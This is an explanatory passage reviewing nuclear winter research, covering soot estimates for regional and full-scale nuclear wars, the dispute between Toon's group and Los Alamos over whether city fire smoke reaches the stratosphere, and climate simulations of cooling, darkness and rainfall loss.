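In the 2007 scenario, fifty 15-kiloton weapons hit the most crowded areas of India and another fifty hit those of Pakistan, with several targets sometimes in the same megacity. Each weapon burned all the fuel within an area of 13 square kilometres. The average fuel load, estimated from population, was 350 kilograms per square metre for the Indian targets and 280 for the Pakistani ones. The fires produced 6.6 Tg of soot, 3.7 Tg from India and 2.9 Tg from Pakistan. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) used a rounder, slightly lower figure of 5 Tg in the companion climate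 simulations, and later modellers kept it.

By 2019, the arsenals and cities of India and Pakistan had grown. Toon and colleagues recalculated the same hundred-weapon war with newer population data and got 8.7 Tg. They then modeled a larger war set in 2025, with 250 warheads on each side. In this scenario, India holds back 100 to deter China, and Pakistan keeps 50 short-range weapons for the battlefield. Excluding weapons that fail or are aimed at isolated sites, 100 explode over Pakistan's urban areas and 150 over India's. Nobody outside the two governments knows the yields, so the researchers tried three.

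| City strikes | Yield of each | Soot after rain over the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 kt | 8.7 Tg |
| 250 | 15 kt | 16.1 Tg |
| 250 | 50 kt | 27.3 Tg |
| 250 | 100 kt | 36.6 Tg |

An upper case, with more city strikes at 100 kilotons, gave 46.8 Tg of soot. If burned area grows in proportion to yield, as the estimate assumes, a 100-kiloton weapon burns almost seven times as much ground as a 15-kiloton one. It makes only a little over twice as much soot, because the additional ground is mostly suburbs with fewer people and less fuel.

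The fuel per inhabitant is probably the weakest assumption here. The rule gives the Indian targets nearly three times as much fuel per square metre as the American ones, only because they are more crowded. But people in poorer countries generally own less that can burn. In 2007, Toon and colleagues looked at car ownership, household waste and the use of wood, paper and food, and concluded that city dwellers in developing countries might have about half as much fuel each. They did not apply this correction to their totals, where it would have cut 6.6 Tg to about 3.3 Tg.

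In 2019 the group argued that rural data had skewed the lower figure, and pointed out that Indian offices hold about as much fuel as British ones. But a survey of homes in Kanpur, also cited by the National Academies, found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. At that rate, reaching 350 kilograms would take about twelve storeys of housing on every square metre of the target, including the streets. Shops, workshops and fuel depots would add to the total, but they seem unlikely to make up most of the difference.

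Population is an unreliable guide to fuel load even within a single rich city. A study of Washington, DC, found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes of fuel per person, depending on land use. In its own check there, Toon's group matched its assumed average to within a few percent, so estimating fuel from population may work for a whole American city but fail for the district a weapon hits. Fuel load is also a main point in the group's dispute with Los Alamos, whose simulated fire burned a suburban site with only about 11 kilograms of fuel per square metre.

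### Where the 150 Tg comes from

Climate modellers were already using 150 Tg for a full-scale war in the 1980s. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) contains the best-known modern calculation behind a figure of that size. It starts from a 2002 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, and assumes that all 4,400 explode over cities, each with a yield of 100 kilotons. The result is 180 Tg of soot, which Toon, Robock and Turco called a lower limit for such a war because the real weapons were more powerful on average.

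The "United States against Russia" scenario includes attacks on seven other countries. Russia aims 1,000 warheads at the United States and 200 at each of France, Germany, Britain, India, Japan and Pakistan. The United States aims 1,100 at Russia and 1,100 at China. The thousand explosions in the United States produce only 28 Tg of soot. The amount of soot depends heavily on where the weapons fall, because the method estimates fuel from population. By this calculation, the 144 warheads of a single American submarine could produce about 23 Tg from Chinese cities but less than 10 Tg from Russian ones.

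This war would involve 4,400 nuclear explosions, but only roughly 4,000 warheads are now deployed worldwide, so the United States and Russia would first have to bring more out of storage.

### Would a real war burn that many city centres?

In 2025 the National Academies committee offered modellers four baseline scenarios. It assumed that a country would mostly aim at military targets, to stop the enemy from launching more weapons.

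| Scenario | Warheads | In or near cities | Yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (United States and Russia) | 2,000 | 400 | 100 kt to 500 kt in cities, up to 1 Mt elsewhere |
| Moderate (United States and China) | 400 | 180 | 100 kt to 1 Mt |
| Regional (India and Pakistan) | 150 | 20 | 20 kt |
| Single weapon, to show resolve | 1 | 0 | 20 kt |

The committee attached no probability to any of its scenarios and warned that the real numbers could be more than twice as high or less than half as high. Even so, its scenarios include far fewer city strikes than Toon's. It has 20 in a war between India and Pakistan, compared with Toon's 100 or 250, and 400 in its largest war, compared with 4,400 in the 2008 calculation.

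The totals follow from the committee's view that a country would probably use only about half of its arsenal. Some warheads are in reserve or under maintenance. Others would be destroyed before launch, be shot down on the way, or fail to work. Leaders might also stop partway, since both sides would probably escalate in steps. Using half the weapons would cut the soot by less than half if planners hit the most crowded places first. Toon and colleagues found that the first 661 weapons in a 2,000-weapon attack on the United States would produce half of all the soot.

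The choice of targets makes a bigger difference. With the 2007 fuel loads for India and Pakistan, the committee's twenty city strikes would produce just under 2 Tg of soot, compared with 16 Tg or more in the 2019 scenarios. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Toon's group picks targets by population density, and airfields and naval bases are seldom in the most crowded part of a city. The committee also notes that weapons are now more accurate and less powerful than in the Cold War, so a strike on a base near a city would probably damage fewer civilian buildings.

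However, many military and industrial targets are in cities. In the late 1980s, Bush, Small and their colleagues studied a hypothetical Soviet attack on 3,030 bases, ports, refineries and fuel stores in the United States. No weapon was aimed at a city as such, yet the attack destroyed half of the country's urban area. Toon and colleagues converted the study's smoke estimate to about 21 Tg of soot, not far below the 28 Tg from their own scenario of a thousand weapons aimed at cities. But the older study assumed 500-kiloton weapons and fifteen times the total explosive power of the thousand-weapon attack, so it is weak evidence of how many city centres a smaller and more precise attack would burn.

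War plans are secret, and a war that began with strikes on military targets might spread to cities. In a 2019 scenario by Toon and colleagues, the war starts with small nuclear weapons used against tanks inside Pakistan, moves on to airfields and depots, and reaches cities on the fourth day. Toon and colleagues think panic, anger and miscommunication could make such a war impossible to stop. This is a judgement about how leaders behave under attack, so it cannot be tested with physics.

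Even if most targets were military, the largest war could still produce a lot of smoke, because its weapons are so powerful. If each of the committee's 400 city strikes burned an area proportional to its yield, as Toon's group assumes, together they would burn up to about 76,000 square kilometres. At 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the average that Bush and colleagues found for American cities, these fires would produce roughly 17 to 26 Tg of soot. The true area would be smaller, since fire zones would overlap or extend into open country, and 150 of the 400 weapons explode at or near the ground, where the heat flash covers only about half as much area. This fuel density is also below the firestorm threshold, so much of the smoke might come from weaker fires that could not carry it as high.

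## Would the smoke reach the stratosphere and stay there?

Two studies used the same NCAR climate model to simulate a hundred-weapon nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and reached very different conclusions. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) found more than a decade of cooling, with the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018), from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, found a slight cooling that blended into ordinary variation within five years.

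Mills's group and the Los Alamos team simulated similar amounts of soot, 5 Tg and about 3.7 Tg, but at different heights. Mills's group started its soot at 9 to 13.5 km, where sunlight warmed it and most of it rose into the stratosphere. In the Los Alamos simulation, most of the soot never got above 9 km. When the Los Alamos team ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot at the height Mills's group had chosen, it found about the same severe cooling. The groups therefore largely agree about what soot does once it is high up, but disagree about whether burning cities would put it there.

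### How a plume climbs

A plume rises as long as it is warmer, and therefore lighter, than the air around it. As it rises, the pressure falls and the air in the plume expands, cooling by about 10°C per kilometre. The surrounding air typically cools by only about 6°C per kilometre, so the temperature difference between a dry plume and its surroundings shrinks by about 4°C per kilometre. The tropical stratosphere begins at about 15 km or higher, so a dry plume at 1 km would have to be nearly 60°C warmer than its surroundings to reach it.

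Mixing with cold air makes it harder for a plume to rise, especially a narrow one, which takes in more outside air for its size. In 2022, two atmospheric scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that to reach the tropical stratosphere, the plume from a fire 10 km in radius would need to be about 66 degrees warmer than the surrounding air, and the plume from a fire 1 km in radius about 300 degrees warmer. They then simulated fires about as intense as the wartime firestorms. At 1 km, the plumes were only about 20 to 30 degrees warmer than the surrounding air, so dry smoke would stop far short of the tropical stratosphere.

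Water vapour condensing in the plume releases heat that can make up the difference, and the droplets release more if they freeze. Ordinary thunderstorms reach the top of the troposphere this way, although the air that feeds them starts out only slightly warmer than its surroundings. A thunderstorm cloud created by a fire is called a pyrocumulonimbus.

The same water can wash the smoke out. Fresh soot repels water, so droplets do not readily form on it until other compounds from the smoke coat it. In wildfire smoke this takes about a day, much longer than the smoke takes to rise. Falling raindrops can still collect soot, and dark, sooty rain fell on Hiroshima after the bombing. Nobody measured how much of the city's soot came down in that rain. Toon's group assumes that rain removes 20 percent of the soot, and the National Academies list this kind of removal among the major unknowns.

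Smoke that stops below the stratosphere may still reach it by self-lofting. Over India and Pakistan the troposphere extends to 16 to 19 km, so Mills's group started its soot several kilometres below the stratosphere, where rain could still remove it. In its simulation, sunlight then lifted 60 to 70 percent of the soot into the stratosphere within about two weeks. The strong subtropical sun helps, as Robock and colleagues had found in 2007. Smoke that starts at 4 km has much further to rise and spends longer among rain clouds.

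Whether smoke reaches the stratosphere also depends on latitude. Over Hamburg, the stratosphere begins at only about 11 km, and by one estimate the plume of the 1943 firestorm rose to between 9 and 12 km. A similar fire in northern Europe or Russia could therefore put smoke directly into the stratosphere. Over India, where the stratosphere begins higher, sunlight would have to heat the smoke and lift it the rest of the way.

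### The Los Alamos simulation

The Los Alamos team tried to calculate the height that Mills's group had assumed. It simulated the fireball, then the fire and the air above it, and passed the resulting soot to the climate model. The target was a generic suburb of Atlanta, Georgia. In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, a comparison of the two studies, the retired meteorologist Hess (2020) writes that the team chose the suburb because it had data on the buildings and vegetation there, and because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target.

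The simulated weapon exploded 324 metres above a 10 km by 10 km square. Some of the team's choices made the fire larger or increased the soot. The simulation had 400,000 ignition points, which merged into one mass fire. The main runs left out rubble, which would have reduced the oxygen reaching the centre. The team also assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, whereas Toon's group assumes that about 2 percent of the fuel's mass does.

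Other choices had the opposite effect. The air was dry, so no vapour condensed. The blast started no fires of its own, and only wooden buildings could burn.

The hundred fires made about 3.7 Tg of soot. The cloud from each fireball rose to about 13 km within minutes, roughly the height handbooks give for a weapon of this size, but it carried little soot. About 0.2 Tg, or 5 percent of the total, got above 12 km. Rain removed 78 percent of the soot at low altitude within two months. Cooling was strongest in the far north. The team found little effect on agriculture compared with earlier studies, and concluded that such a war was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling.

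### The objections and the reply

In a 2019 comment, Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen argued that the team had simulated the wrong fire. Hess describes their three main objections.

They objected first to the fuel load. They calculated that the square held an average of 9.1 kilograms of fuel per square metre, but that the 13 square kilometres a weapon of this size would burn held only 1.4. A firestorm needs about 40. For the fifty most important urban targets in India and Pakistan, Toon's group had estimated between 126 and 945. They also objected that dry air removed a major source of lift, and that the team had simulated only 40 minutes of burning. The fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo lasted for many hours.

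The Los Alamos team answered the point about fuel with new simulations in Reisner, Koo and colleagues' *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). Raising the fuel load from about 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre only doubled the soot. A load of 720 kilograms, 72 times the original, produced about six times as much soot. The team attributed this to dense fires using up oxygen faster than the wind can replace it.

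This explanation is plausible, but it makes the length of the simulation more important. Burning 720 kilograms of wood takes about fifteen times the oxygen in the lowest 200 metres of air above a square metre of ground. Such a fire can burn only as fast as fresh air arrives, so it should last for hours, and a short simulation would count only the first part of its soot.

The team replied that only the first part of the fire matters. In its view, paper and other thin fuels burn almost at once and send up a burst of heat that makes the air aloft more stable. Furniture and other thick fuels burn or smoulder later, and less of their smoke rises high. Hiroshima is evidence against this, at least for a largely wooden city. The violent winds there did not begin until nearly three hours after the explosion, so the fire was probably most intense long after the period the team simulated.

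Reisner and colleagues conceded that their fire had not become a firestorm. They argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities anyway, because concrete buildings burn poorly and collapse into rubble that smothers the fire. They also agreed that condensation needed more research, but pointed out that heavier rain might remove more than 20 percent of the soot and cancel the extra lift. They added that by assuming all carbon became soot, they had overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

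The dispute over concrete is the hardest to settle, because no nuclear weapon has ever struck a modern concrete city. Surveys of Indian offices and homes show that such buildings contain a good deal of combustible material, but not how much of it would burn after a collapse. In a 2019 seminar, Reisner reported that newer simulations of a 100-kiloton weapon had also produced no firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago. He did not rule out a climate effect, but according to Hess, he estimated that an attack would have to hit at least 50 to 100 cities in a region to have a significant one.

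### What happens when fuel and humidity change

The 2018 simulation combined little fuel with dry air, so it could not show which kept the smoke low. Three later studies varied the amount of fuel and the humidity.

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory simulated individual plumes in a weather model that included moisture, then fed the soot from a hundred of them into a climate model. When each fire burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate did not change. When each burned 160 kilograms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The higher figure is within the range of estimates for the districts of Hamburg that burned in 1943.

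In this result, more fuel both makes more soot and lifts it higher. At 10 kilograms per square metre, a hundred fires of 13 square kilometres each would burn 13 Tg of fuel. If 2 percent became soot, that would be 0.26 Tg, about a twentieth of the 5 Tg in the usual scenario and too little to produce the cooling that Mills's group found, even if all of it reached the stratosphere. At 160 kilograms, the same fires would make about 4 Tg. The Livermore study deliberately assumed severe fires, with every weapon starting a large fire on flat ground with evenly spread fuel.

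In *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) kept the fuel the same and varied the weather. They simulated fires with a radius of 2 km for a 15-kiloton weapon and 4 km for a 100-kiloton weapon. Each fire burned for 90 minutes, and the stratosphere began at 12 km.

| Fire radius | Wind (m/s) | Relative humidity | Smoke above 9 km | Smoke above 12 km |
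|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0.5 | 0% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 km | 2.5 | 0% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 km | 7.5 | 0% | 0.01% | none |
| 2 km | 2.5 | 25% | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 km | 2.5 | 75% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| 4 km | 2.5 | 0% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 km | 2.5 | 75% | 19.8% | 2.6% |

Humidity made the biggest difference. The smaller fire put more than thirty times as much smoke above 12 km in humid air as in dry air. Less smoke rose that high in slightly moist air than in dry air, because the moisture produced enough rain to bring smoke down but too little heat to lift much more of it. The larger fire made about four times as much smoke as the smaller one, so it lofted more in total, though a smaller share.

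Even in humid air, most of the smoke stayed below 9 km. But the simulated fires were weak compared with a firestorm. The densest fuel in the model was logging debris, at 13 kilograms per square metre, and most of it burned within the first few minutes. The model also did not include self-lofting, which could later have raised some of the smoke that stopped between 9 and 12 km.

The Berkeley scientists rebuilt the Los Alamos fire as closely as they could and changed only the humidity. In dry air, the smoke collected at about 5 km. At 70 percent relative humidity, it rose to 12 km, where the stratosphere began in that setup. It rose at least that high whenever humidity was above 50 percent, and at 20 percent or less it behaved almost as it did in dry air. The Los Alamos simulation therefore probably put its smoke too low for most weather. The Berkeley simulation did not let rain remove soot,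 so it shows how high the plume would rise but not how much soot would remain in it.

With about the same fuel load, the Berkeley plume reached the stratosphere while the weakest Livermore plumes stopped at 2 to 4 km. The rate of burning probably accounts for much of the difference. The Berkeley team assumed that most of the fuel burned in about an hour, which gives roughly 40 kilowatts of heat per square metre. The weakest Livermore fire gave off 10. Predicting the height of a city's smoke therefore requires knowing how quickly the fuel burns as well as how much there is, and rubble could slow the burning a great deal.

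### What wildfire smoke shows

Satellites have tracked smoke into the stratosphere only from large wildfires. In August 2017, thunderstorms over fires in British Columbia put about 0.3 Tg of smoke there. Pengfei Yu, Toon and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that the smoke rose from 12 to 23 km within two months and that satellites could still detect it after more than eight months. Their model matched the speed of the rise when soot made up about 2 percent of the smoke, or roughly 0.006 Tg.

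The Australian fires of 2019–2020 were bigger, and some of their smoke eventually reached 35 km. Three studies estimated the mass of smoke in the stratosphere at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 Tg, and the National Academies use an average of 1.1 Tg. If 2 to 2.5 percent of this was soot, as models of the smoke's rise suggest, the fires put about 0.02 to 0.03 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. The usual India–Pakistan scenario assumes around 200 times as much soot.

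Both sides cite wildfires. Robock, Toon and Bardeen pointed to the British Columbia fires as proof that condensation can lift smoke into the stratosphere. The Los Alamos team cited large forest fires as evidence that significant cooling is unlikely, and argued that fires with such tall plumes are exceptional. Both points are valid but limited. The wildfires show that condensation can lift smoke this high and that smoke with very little soot can loft itself, but they were too small to test how the climate would respond to several teragrams of soot.

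The Australian fires also provide a rough check on how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies estimated that they released 7.5 Tg of particles at the surface and that about 28 percent reached the stratosphere, plus or minus 27 percentage points. The 28 percent is the average of a wide, skewed range of possible values. Dividing the central estimate of the mass that reached the stratosphere by the central estimate of the mass released gives only about 15 percent. Both figures are much lower than the 80 percent that Toon's group assumes would survive the rain above a burning city. But the Australian estimate includes many weaker fires that never produced a thunderstorm, so it probably understates the share of smoke that the most intense fires sent to the stratosphere.

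Several differences between cities and forests suggest that smoke from a city firestorm would rise higher than wildfire smoke. A city can hold ten times as much fuel per square metre as dense forest. A nuclear weapon would also set a compact area alight almost at once, while a wildfire usually burns along a front. In simulations, a compact fire sends its smoke higher than a line of fire covering the same area, because less cold air mixes into the plume. City smoke would probably also contain a larger share of soot, from oil and plastics, and would heat up faster in sunlight. However, collapsed buildings and slow-burning rubble, which forests don't have, would tend to keep city smoke lower.

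### How long the soot would stay

Estimates of how long the soot would last also differ. Researchers usually report how long the soot's mass takes to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. Mills's group calculated 8.7 years, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. After a decade, about 32 percent of the soot would remain if that time were 8.7 years, and about 8 percent if it were 4 years. The Los Alamos team got 8.4 years for soot placed at the altitudes Mills's group had used and 4.2 years for the lower-altitude soot in its own simulations. In the Livermore simulations, the soot dimmed sunlight for about four years. Earlier work had found 8 to 15 years.

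How high the soot rises explains part of the spread, and the make-up of the particles probably explains more. Some simulations treat the smoke as pure soot, which heats up and rises faster than a mixture would. The Los Alamos and Mills simulations also kept particle size fixed, although particles would grow as they collided and stuck together, and larger ones settle faster. Both simplifications could make the simulated soot last too long. The British Columbia smoke disappeared about 40 percent sooner than a standard model predicted, and Yu's group attributed this to ozone breaking down the smoke's organic matter. City smoke might contain less organic matter, so it is unclear how far this applies.

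There may also be an error in the opposite direction. According to the National Academies, the model of the upper atmosphere used in several nuclear war studies moves air through much of the stratosphere faster than observations suggest, which by itself would make the model remove soot too soon.

### Do institutional interests explain the split?

Some people suspect that the groups reach conclusions that suit their employers or causes. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) pointed out that Los Alamos makes nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons laboratories, helped pay for the Los Alamos study. The weapons it maintains would be harder to justify if even a small nuclear war could cause a global famine.

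There are also reasons to suspect bias on the other side. Robock and Toon have argued for years for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, and severe forecasts support that argument. Hess wrote his comparison for a project whose sponsors included a university centre for nuclear abolition. He concluded that disarmament policy should assume the worst case until research settles the question, because so many lives are at stake. That may be sensible policy, but it doesn't help determine how high the smoke would rise.

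The published results don't consistently match these interests. Livermore is also a weapons laboratory with money from the same agency, but its scientists found that a hundred dense city fires would send soot into the stratosphere and cool the Earth. Toon and Bardeen co-wrote Redfern's study, in which none of the dry plumes put more than 1.3 percent of its smoke above 12 km. The Los Alamos team itself showed that 5 Tg of soot at high altitude would have severe effects.

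Affiliations may still influence which fire a group chooses to simulate and which assumptions seem natural. Other researchers can check for this only if they can repeat the work. Redfern's group used an open-source weather model that anyone can run. But the Berkeley scientists had to estimate the heat of the fire in the Los Alamos simulation from published figures, because the laboratory had neither reported nor archived the exact values.

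### The National Academies' verdict and the UN panel

Congress ordered the National Academies' review in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and the nuclear security agency paid for it. In the review's first phase, members used classified information to assess computer models of the smoke from nuclear fires. The published report comes from the second phase and endorses neither side.

The committee's findings count against both groups' methods. It noted that many studies simply place soot just below the stratosphere, where the soot is bound to rise, and it wanted researchers to calculate the height instead. Mills's group placed its soot this way. The committee also called moisture and cloud processes essential to any simulation of plume rise, and the Los Alamos study left them out. It considered atmospheric models largely capable of predicting how high a plume will rise if they have the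 right information about the fire, but existing models of how cities ignite and burn are often inadequate.

The committee mainly recommended a series of model comparisons, like those climate scientists have used for decades. Several groups would simulate the same fire with the same fuel and weather, so that any remaining disagreement would come from the models. They would then pass their results to the next set of modellers as a range, with a low and a high case, and so on from the fire to the climate and the harvest. The committee also wanted researchers to test plume models against wildfire thunderstorms. At the launch in June 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies urged researchers to spend less effort on worst cases and to study the whole range of possible outcomes.

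In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel of 21 members on the effects of nuclear war. France, Russia and Britain voted against it. The panel must report in 2027 on the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, locally, regionally and worldwide, from the first days to decades later. The Assembly asked it to cover climate, agriculture, public health and the economy, as well as radioactivity, which the National Academies left out, and to identify where more research is needed. It will be the first UN study of the subject since the late 1980s.

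## How dark and cold would it get, and for how long?

Soot high in the atmosphere cools the surface by absorbing sunlight before it reaches the ground. The absorbed energy heats the soot and the surrounding air, and much of it then escapes to space as infrared radiation without warming the surface. The National Academies reviewed one simulation of a small nuclear war in which the air about 50 km up warmed by roughly 80°C.

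Climate modellers usually start their simulations with the soot already high in the atmosphere, so their results show what would follow if it got there. Los Alamos and Toon's group disagree about whether it would get that high.

### How much light the soot would block

Spread evenly over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, the 150 Tg of soot from a full-scale war comes to about 0.29 grams per square metre. A gram of fine soot absorbs the light falling on about 7 square metres, over three times as much as the example for the mixed smoke of the 1983 forecast assumed. The optical depth is 0.29 × 7, or about 2, and the share of a direct beam that gets through is

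e^(−optical depth) = e^(−2.06) ≈ 0.13

With the sun overhead, about 13 percent of the direct light would reach the ground through 150 Tg of soot. With 5 Tg, there would be about 0.01 grams of soot above each square metre, giving an optical depth of about 0.07 and blocking about 7 percent of the light. Thirty times as much soot blocks only about thirteen times as much light because the top of a thick layer absorbs most of the light before it reaches the rest.

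Full climate models give somewhat different figures. The sun is seldom overhead, so light usually crosses the soot at a slant and passes through more of it. Soot spreads unevenly, and some of it falls out each year. Particles also stick together, and the size and shape of the clumps affect how much light each gram absorbs.

The National Academies compared several simulations in the second year after a war, when the soot had spread over both hemispheres. Up to about 5 teragrams, each teragram of soot still in the stratosphere reduced the sunlight at the surface by about 2.7 watts per square metre. The ground normally gets about 185 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and the whole planet, so the loss is about 1.5 percent per teragram, close to the 1.4 percent given by the simple formula. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since slanting light increases the loss and clumping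 of the soot can reduce it.

Each additional teragram of soot blocks less sunlight than the one before. On the curve that the National Academies fitted to the simulations, the first 20 Tg in the stratosphere reduces sunlight at the ground by about 50 watts per square metre, and the next 20 Tg by about 30. The curve levels off at a loss of 123 watts per square metre, or two-thirds of normal sunlight. That limit comes from a handful of simulations rather than a law of physics, and under the simple formula, enough soot would leave the ground almost completely dark.

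Real smoke also contains organic matter, which most simulations leave out. When Francesco Pausata and colleagues added 15 Tg of it to 5 Tg of soot, the loss of sunlight in the first year grew by about 20 percent. The Livermore team made the same addition and found a 75 percent increase. Organic matter also makes the particles clump and settle sooner, so it could make the first year darker but the episode shorter. The National Academies think modellers who leave it out have probably underestimated the loss of the visible light that plants use.

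### Why land cools in weeks and the ocean takes years

The top layer of soil stores about as much heat as one metre of seawater, but wind and waves mix roughly the top 70 metres of the ocean, so the ocean cools much more slowly than land. If the surface lost 10 watts per square metre, one metre of water would cool by 1°C in about five days, and 70 metres would take nearly a year. The cooling slows as the surface gets colder and gives off less heat, until it reaches a new balance. Land can reach this balance within a month, while the upper ocean needs about a decade.

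Other changes would add to the cooling. Snow and sea ice would spread and reflect more of the remaining sunlight. Colder air would hold less water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Climate scientists understand both effects fairly well. They are less certain about clouds, which would probably also add to the cooling if the smoke stayed in the stratosphere. Smoke lower down could change how clouds form and how long they last, and nobody yet knows whether that would raise or lower the temperature.

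Rainfall would decline because less water evaporates from a colder surface. It declined over both land and sea after large volcanic eruptions such as Pinatubo in 1991, mostly in the wet tropics and the summer monsoon regions.

### Simulations from 5 to 150 Tg

Modellers have studied the 5 Tg war between India and Pakistan more than any other case. In the simulations that the National Academies compared, about 3.5 Tg of soot remained aloft in the second year, and the ground received about 10 watts per square metre less sunlight. The global average temperature fell by about 1.4°C in the coldest year, roughly as much as the planet has warmed since the nineteenth century. For small wars, the National Academies suggest a rule of thumb of about 0.27°C of cooling per teragram of soot placed in the upper troposphere.

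The cooling would begin one to three months after the war, mostly on land between the equator and 40 degrees north. Within six to nine months it would spread to all land in the Northern Hemisphere and reach South America, southern Africa and Australia. Sunlight would be weakest in the first year, but global cooling would be greatest two to four years after the war because the ocean cools slowly.

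Cooling varied widely around the average. In the simulation that Mills's group reported in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, most of the ocean surface cooled by 0.5 to 1°C between the second and sixth years. Land in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere cooled by up to 1.5°C. Land between 30 and 60 degrees north, which includes most of the United States, Europe and northern China, cooled by 1.5 to 5°C in summer and 2 to 8°C in winter. The frost-free season there also got shorter.

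Sunlight would take about 7 to 10 years to return to normal, or less if there were less soot, and temperatures would recover several years later. The models differ most on these recovery times because they remove soot at very different speeds. The Livermore model removes it quickly, which would mean a much shorter risk of famine from the same war.

In the larger India-Pakistan wars that Toon and colleagues simulated in 2019, 16 to 36 Tg of soot cut sunlight by 20 to 35 percent, the global average temperature by 2 to 5°C and rainfall by 15 to 30 percent. This middle range of soot may be more relevant than its place in the literature suggests, because the 400 city strikes in the National Academies' largest scenario could produce a similar amount.

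In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (2007), Robock, Oman and Stenchikov used a NASA climate model to revisit the full-scale war, simulating 50 and 150 Tg of soot. Their model included the atmosphere up to 80 km, and their simulations covered a decade, whereas those of the 1980s typically covered weeks or months. Sunlight heated the soot, which rose into the middle and upper stratosphere and stayed there much longer than earlier researchers had thought. Robock and colleagues concluded that 150 Tg would still cause a nuclear winter, despite the milder forecasts of the late 1980s.

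Twelve years later, *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the 150 Tg case with the NCAR model that Mills's group had used. This version had a finer grid and let soot particles grow into loose, branching clumps. The clumps settled sooner, so the soot did not last as long as in the NASA model, but the climate effects were no weaker. Saturation probably explains part of this, because thinning a very thick soot layer lets little extra light through.

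In both models, the global average temperature dropped by more than 8°C, and much of the Northern Hemisphere was below freezing in summer. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the drop in the newer simulation was almost 10°C and that the growing season shrank by 90 percent in many parts of the mid-latitudes. A cut that large would reduce a six-month growing season to less than three weeks.

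The table compares the three sizes of war.

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Loss of sunlight | Global cooling at its worst | Loss of rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | about 6% | 1.4°C | about 5% |
| 16–36 Tg | 20–35% | 2–5°C | 15–30% |
| 150 Tg | about 60% | more than 8°C | about half |

The sunlight and rainfall figures for 5 and 150 Tg are rough estimates from the National Academies' curves. The 150 Tg figures assume that 75 to 100 Tg is still aloft in the second year. The first months would be darker, with sunlight closer to the 13 percent in the simple example.

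The two 150 Tg simulations agree, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the details of one model. But Robock co-wrote both papers, and no other group has published a comparable simulation of this case.

### A war in eastern Europe and a puzzling warm summer

Until recently, nearly all studies of smaller nuclear wars concerned India and Pakistan. In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (2026), Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues at the University of Exeter used a British climate model to simulate nuclear explosions along the front line near the Ukraine-Russia border. In the first year, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average, but Russia cooled by 5°C and the United States by 4°C. Sunlight over the United States fell by about 30 watts per square metre, and rainfall over mid-latitude croplands fell by about 40 percent.

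The tropical rain belt also moved 2 to 6 degrees south (roughly 200 to 700 km), because it shifts toward the warmer hemisphere and the smoke cooled the north more than the south. Many tropical farmers depend on the belt's yearly arrival. The climate effects lasted about six years, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. The researchers also tracked radioactive material attached to the soot, about 40 percent of which fell in the Southern Hemisphere.

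The Exeter results resemble those for 5 Tg of soot from a war between India and Pakistan, so one more climate model supports the view that soot in the stratosphere would cool distant countries. The results are weaker evidence about an actual war on that front, because the simulation starts from a large amount of soot in the stratosphere, which weapons used against troops in open country would be unlikely to produce.

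A Canadian model unexpectedly produced land-surface warming. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues placed 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia during the first week of January in a preprint, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025). They ran the 20 Tg case fifteen times, starting from different years of a simulated normal climate, and the 12, 16 and 24 Tg cases three times each. The table gives the change in global average surface temperature.

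| Period | 12 Tg | 24 Tg |
|---|---|---|
| First January and February | −0.39°C | −0.60°C |
| First June to August | +0.36°C | −0.10°C |
| Years 6 to 15 | −0.17°C | −0.62°C |

In the 20 Tg case, parts of the northern continents cooled by about 8°C in the first two months. In the summer, the area around Tibet warmed by 3 to 5°C, and parts of western North America by 2 to 3°C. The cold then returned, mainly at high latitudes. Rainfall stayed below normal throughout, even during the warm summer.

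Cheung and colleagues attribute the warmth to the height of the soot, much of which stayed in the lower atmosphere for the first months and heated the air there. The warm air sent about 6 extra watts per square metre of infrared radiation to the ground. Warm air above a cooler surface also suppresses rising currents and evaporation, which normally carry heat away from the ground. The regions that warmed most are dry and have bright surfaces, which reflect light that can heat the soot from below.

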